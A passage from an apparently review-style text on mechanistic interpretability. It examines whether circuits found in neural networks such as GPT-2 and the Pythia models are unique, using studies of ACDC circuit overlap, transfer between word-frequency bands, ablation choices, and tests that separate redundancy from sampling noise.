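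Enumerating every circuit avoids this ambiguity. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that made no errors. They could also explain each circuit's neurons as logic gates in hundreds of ways. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-and-explanation pairs rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one.

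The count of 85 overstates the number of distinct mechanisms, because the circuits didn't have to be minimal. A perfect circuit with one idle connection added counts as a second perfect circuit, and six idle connections would give 64 versions of the same mechanism. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once also had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model does far more than four tasks, so it might have fewer explanations than these small networks. The experiment still shows that zero error isn't enough to pick out one circuit, even when the test involves no randomness.

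Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 by penalising a new search for reusing edges from an earlier one. They found two IOI circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each chose the right name on every prompt when all other edges were set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, compared with about 46 expected by chance. Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

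These two circuits are not backups for each other, however. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The model still had 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in the second circuit, which had scored 100% on its own. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the many other edges left in the model interfere with the second circuit. The search also favored circuits whose removal destroys performance on the task, so it may have missed true backups. Several circuits can therefore each be sufficient for the task, even though removing any one of them entirely makes the model fail.

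In a similar case, Chen and colleagues removed three edges from GPT-2 small. Removing them singly did little damage, but removing them in pairs did a great deal. The edges look redundant, but they form a single chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 10.7, then to the output. Once the last edge is cut, the chain no longer reaches the output directly, so cutting the middle edge as well should change little, yet accuracy collapsed. Two interchangeable routes don't explain that, although the case still shows how misleading single-edge drops can be.

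### Word frequency and the Pythia circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a model uses different circuits to copy rare and common words. They grouped words by their frequency in Pythia's training text into four bands, centred on about 2, 8, 29 and 100 occurrences per million tokens. All the words were lower-case, and the bands had the same mix of word lengths. For a fifth, control condition, they drew words from all the bands in proportion to their frequency. They drew three separate datasets for each of five models in each condition and ran ACDC on each dataset, which gave 75 circuits. For each model, they used the same τ in every condition, chosen by the sweep described earlier.

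| Model | Jaccard index within a band | Between bands | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 (0.023 to 0.042) |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 (0.024 to 0.041) |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 (0.010 to 0.022) |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 (0.003 to 0.023) |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 (0.008 to 0.030) |

Word frequency has a small effect on which edges ACDC keeps, and every interval for that effect excludes zero. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from the same frequency band share about 56% of their edges, and two from different bands share about 54%. Across the models, this gap is 0.5 to 1.5 times the standard deviation of the overlap between draws. A researcher who compared one rare-word circuit with one common-word circuit would see a large difference and could easily attribute it to frequency, but nearly all of it would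 also appear between two circuits from the same band.

The edges that appeared in all five conditions were fairly stable, with 57–82% of them, depending on the model, recurring in all three draws. Only 1–2% of the edges that appeared in just one condition did so, which is about what chance would produce. If every edge had a one-in-five chance of selection in each search, whatever the band, then 0.2³/(1 − 0.8³), or 1.6%, of the edges selected at least once in a band's three draws would be selected all three times.

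Overlap within a band is lowest in the largest model, and Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that larger models have more redundant pathways. But the searches in the three largest models used fewer prompts, so some of the decline in overlap may be sampling noise.

### Whether the circuits do the same job

To test whether the differences between circuits matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues began with the core, the edges found in all five conditions. They added the extra edges from one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. If the boost is the rise in accuracy over the core alone, then

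transfer efficiency = (average boost on the other conditions) / (boost on the edges' own band).

A value of 100% means the extra edges help every condition equally, and a value near zero means they help only their own condition. Values ranged from 81% in Pythia-70m to 97% in Pythia-1.4b. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1–3 percentage points.

The added edges must have been everything in the circuit outside the core, including edges shared by two, three or four conditions, although Bayat Makou and colleagues describe them as specific to one band. In Pythia-410m, the full circuits average 96.4% accuracy and the core keeps 53.3% of that, or 51.4%. Adding the reported boost of 45.0 points gives exactly 96.4%. The other models' figures also add up, within rounding. Transfer efficiency therefore describes how well whole circuits transfer. Other results suggest that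 the edges unique to one condition contribute very little. They score 0% on their own, and in the models above 70M, edges found in at least three conditions recover at least 99% of the accuracy that the core lacks.

The average also combines two directions of transfer that gave different results. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, slightly above the native circuits' average of 90.7%. In the other direction, circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer bands, where native circuits averaged 82.9%. A loss of 11 points is too large for the circuits to count as interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of what the others have. That explanation is plausible, and the asymmetry resembles the one-way transfer that Rai and colleagues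 found between variants of a task. On the grammar task, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

The circuits do the task about equally well, but they mostly fail on different prompts. In the models above 70M, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples, but two circuits with 88% accuracy would match on 79% even if their mistakes were unrelated. After correcting for chance, Bayat Makou and colleagues found agreement near zero for pairs from the same band and 0.15–0.27 for pairs from different bands, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

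### Whether the small advantage is real

Circuits did slightly better on their own band than on the others, by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Under resample ablation, this advantage was significant in all five models (p ≤ 0.028). Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the test with mean and zero ablation. The table gives the boosts in percentage points, first for a circuit's own band and then for the others.

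| Model | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 12.2 / 9.9 | 11.5 / 9.9 | −11.5 / −12.7 |
| Pythia-160m | 30.4 / 28.2 | 40.1 / 38.6 | 12.7 / 12.7 |
| Pythia-410m | 45.0 / 43.4 | 36.1 / 29.3 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Pythia-1b | 51.3 / 48.5 | 42.7 / 35.8 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 75.6 / 73.3 | 14.1 / 9.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 |

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage probably comes from resample ablation itself, because it was not significant in any model under mean ablation (p ≥ 0.093) and largely vanished under zero ablation. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models grew to between 4.8 and 6.9 points, but missed significance because the results were noisier. Zero ablation is little help in judging the same three models, since it nearly stopped their circuits from working and left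 no room for an advantage. In Pythia-70m, the extra edges made accuracy worse. Pythia-160m was the only model whose circuits kept working while the advantage disappeared. A result that is significant under one ablation and not under another isn't evidence that the two ablations differ, as Bayat Makou and colleagues note about their own grammar results.

The transfer test's 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points also assumes that the 15 comparisons for each model are independent, but they come from only three draws. If the five comparisons within a draw rose and fell together, the smallest advantage the test could reliably detect would be √5 times larger, or about 3 to 6 points. For the overlap gap, three draws gave at least 89% power in four models but only 69% in Pythia-1b. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five draws for models of that size or larger.

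Their positive control is more reassuring. In the six small transformers that used different components for the two cues, the Jaccard index was 0.789 between circuits for the same cue and 0.211 between circuits for different cues, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency between the cues was about −6%, so edges for one cue did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a near-complete separation. It might still miss a few extra edges that matter mainly for rare words, and Bayat Makou and colleagues note that it may not detect mechanisms that compete naturally in a pretrained model.

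They also swapped activations between bands at the final token. In the models above 70M, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether that activation came from the same band. But these figures are for the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. By the last layer, the activation largely contains the answer, so the test shows that the bands store their answers in the same format but doesn't show that they compute them in the same way.

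The study covers one family of models, two tasks and one property of words. ACDC also gives each edge a single verdict for all token positions, so two bands that used the same edge at different positions would look alike. Bayat Makou and colleagues found small differences of this kind using attribution scores, but they did not rerun the search position by position. Their results support the conclusion that structural differences between circuits are poor evidence of different mechanisms, but they don't establish that all 75 circuits work the same way.

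### Majority votes and stable cores

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them select. Voting across conditions worked much better than requiring unanimity. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges found in all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three kept nearly all of it. The evidence for voting across draws is less clear. In the main text, a gain of about five percentage points in accuracy is attributed to a majority vote, but in a summary table the same gain is attributed to union circuits, which keep every edge that any draw selected. Union circuits are larger, so a gain would be unsurprising.

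Redundancy helps explain why unanimity fails. Suppose a model needs one of several interchangeable edges, and each search keeps one of them at random. With three searches, the chance that the combined circuit contains any of these edges is as follows:

| Interchangeable edges | Majority vote | Unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 25% |
| 3 | 78% | 11% |
| 10 | 28% | 1% |

When two edges are equally good, a majority vote over three searches keeps one and drops the other, and another researcher's three searches would keep the dropped edge half of the time. With ten alternatives, the vote usually discards them all.

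Noise alone could produce the same pattern. If every useful edge had an 80% chance of selection in each search, 33% of them would be selected in all five searches and 94% in a majority. The success of the majority core in Pythia therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

Other methods of finding stable edges have the same weakness with redundant parts. *Certified Circuits* includes a component only if its probability of selection is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains. On image classifiers, repeated runs with different random seeds produced very similar circuits, with an average Jaccard index of 0.973. But if two interchangeable components each had a 50% chance of selection, a threshold above 50% would exclude both, and the resulting circuit would be stable but incomplete.

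A stable core is still worth reporting, since an average overlap doesn't show whether the circuits have one. The Pythia circuits do, and in Pythia-1b it included every head that Bayat Makou and colleagues classified as an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copies what came next. In Pythia-410m, the core included seven of the eight induction heads. Heads that mainly attend to the start-of-text marker were under-represented in the core, which suggests that it is more than the general-purpose machinery that Li and Subramani found in circuits for unrelated tasks.

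For edges outside the core, researchers could report groups instead of single edges. In the example with A and B, they would report that removing either edge alone causes a drop of about 0.01 and removing both causes a drop of about 0.5. This describes the model better than a verdict on either edge, and it doesn't depend on which edge the search tested first.

### Separating redundancy from noise

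The most direct test for a pair of parts is to ablate them separately and together on new prompts, and compute

interaction = drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B).

The interaction is large and positive if two edges back each other up, and close to zero if they have small independent effects that move back and forth across a cutoff. You can measure the drops from ablating each edge alone and both together on the same prompts, so an interval for the interaction is easy to bootstrap.

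In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three models of one to two billion parameters questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, in this example who the main character is. This usually changed the model's preferred answer, here from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing all 12 changed the preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

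Redundancy doesn't seem to explain this, because only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had a clear interaction. The effects mostly added up, though subsets had somewhat less effect than the sum of their parts. Suppose each of 12 neurons shifts the logit difference by 1. If the model starts with a lead of 4.5 for Scar, any five neurons will reverse it, and two groups of five need not overlap. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must share at least two. Yavuz found the same tendency, with separate subsets in 13 of 15 cases where the initial lead was below 4 and in 4 of 13 where it was higher, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. Several sufficient circuits can therefore exist without any backups, because many combinations of small effects reach the same total. The same could happen whenever a researcher selects a circuit by a target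 such as 80% faithfulness.

Yavuz also measured how much the results changed when the software processed the same inputs in different batch sizes. The differences reached 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model, because the calculations used low-precision numbers. Yavuz counted an interaction only if it was at least three times that large, so weaker backups could have gone unnoticed. The selection also favoured neurons with large individual effects, which a neuron with a perfect backup doesn't have.

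Testing every pair is impossible in a large circuit, since 3,000 edges form about 4.5 million pairs, but repeated searches can suggest which ones to test. If edges A and B are interchangeable, most circuits should contain exactly one of them. If each instead has an independent 50% chance of selection, only about half of the circuits will. Bayat Makou and colleagues have 15 circuits for each model. The chance that all 15 contain exactly one member of an independent pair is 0.5¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000, so about 137 of 4.5 million such pairs would show this pattern by luck. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that two edges are interchangeable, but it is a reason to test them by ablating both together.

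Another test is to vary the number of prompts. Edges that come and go because of sampling noise should settle down as prompts are added, while those that replace each other because of testing order should continue to do so. Wu and colleagues' conductance scores often gave more consistent circuits from the same number of prompts, which shows that some of the variation comes from the scoring method. In Chen and colleagues' ACDC runs, by contrast, changing only the order of the heads altered most of the edges. Nobody has yet varied the number of prompts and the order together, which would show how much each contributes.

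Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their results don't establish whether the model contains several independent routes, and that only ablating multiple circuits could do so. The circuits they already have are enough for this test. A researcher could take two circuits from different draws and, in the full model, ablate the edges found only in the first, then those found only in the second, then both sets together. If the sets are substitutes, ablating either one alone will do little damage, but ablating both will do a lot. If most of these edges are noise, ablating both will also do little. In Pythia-1.4b, each set would contain about 1,000 edges, enough to cause damage for unrelated reasons, so the researcher should also ablate random sets of the same size, separately and together.
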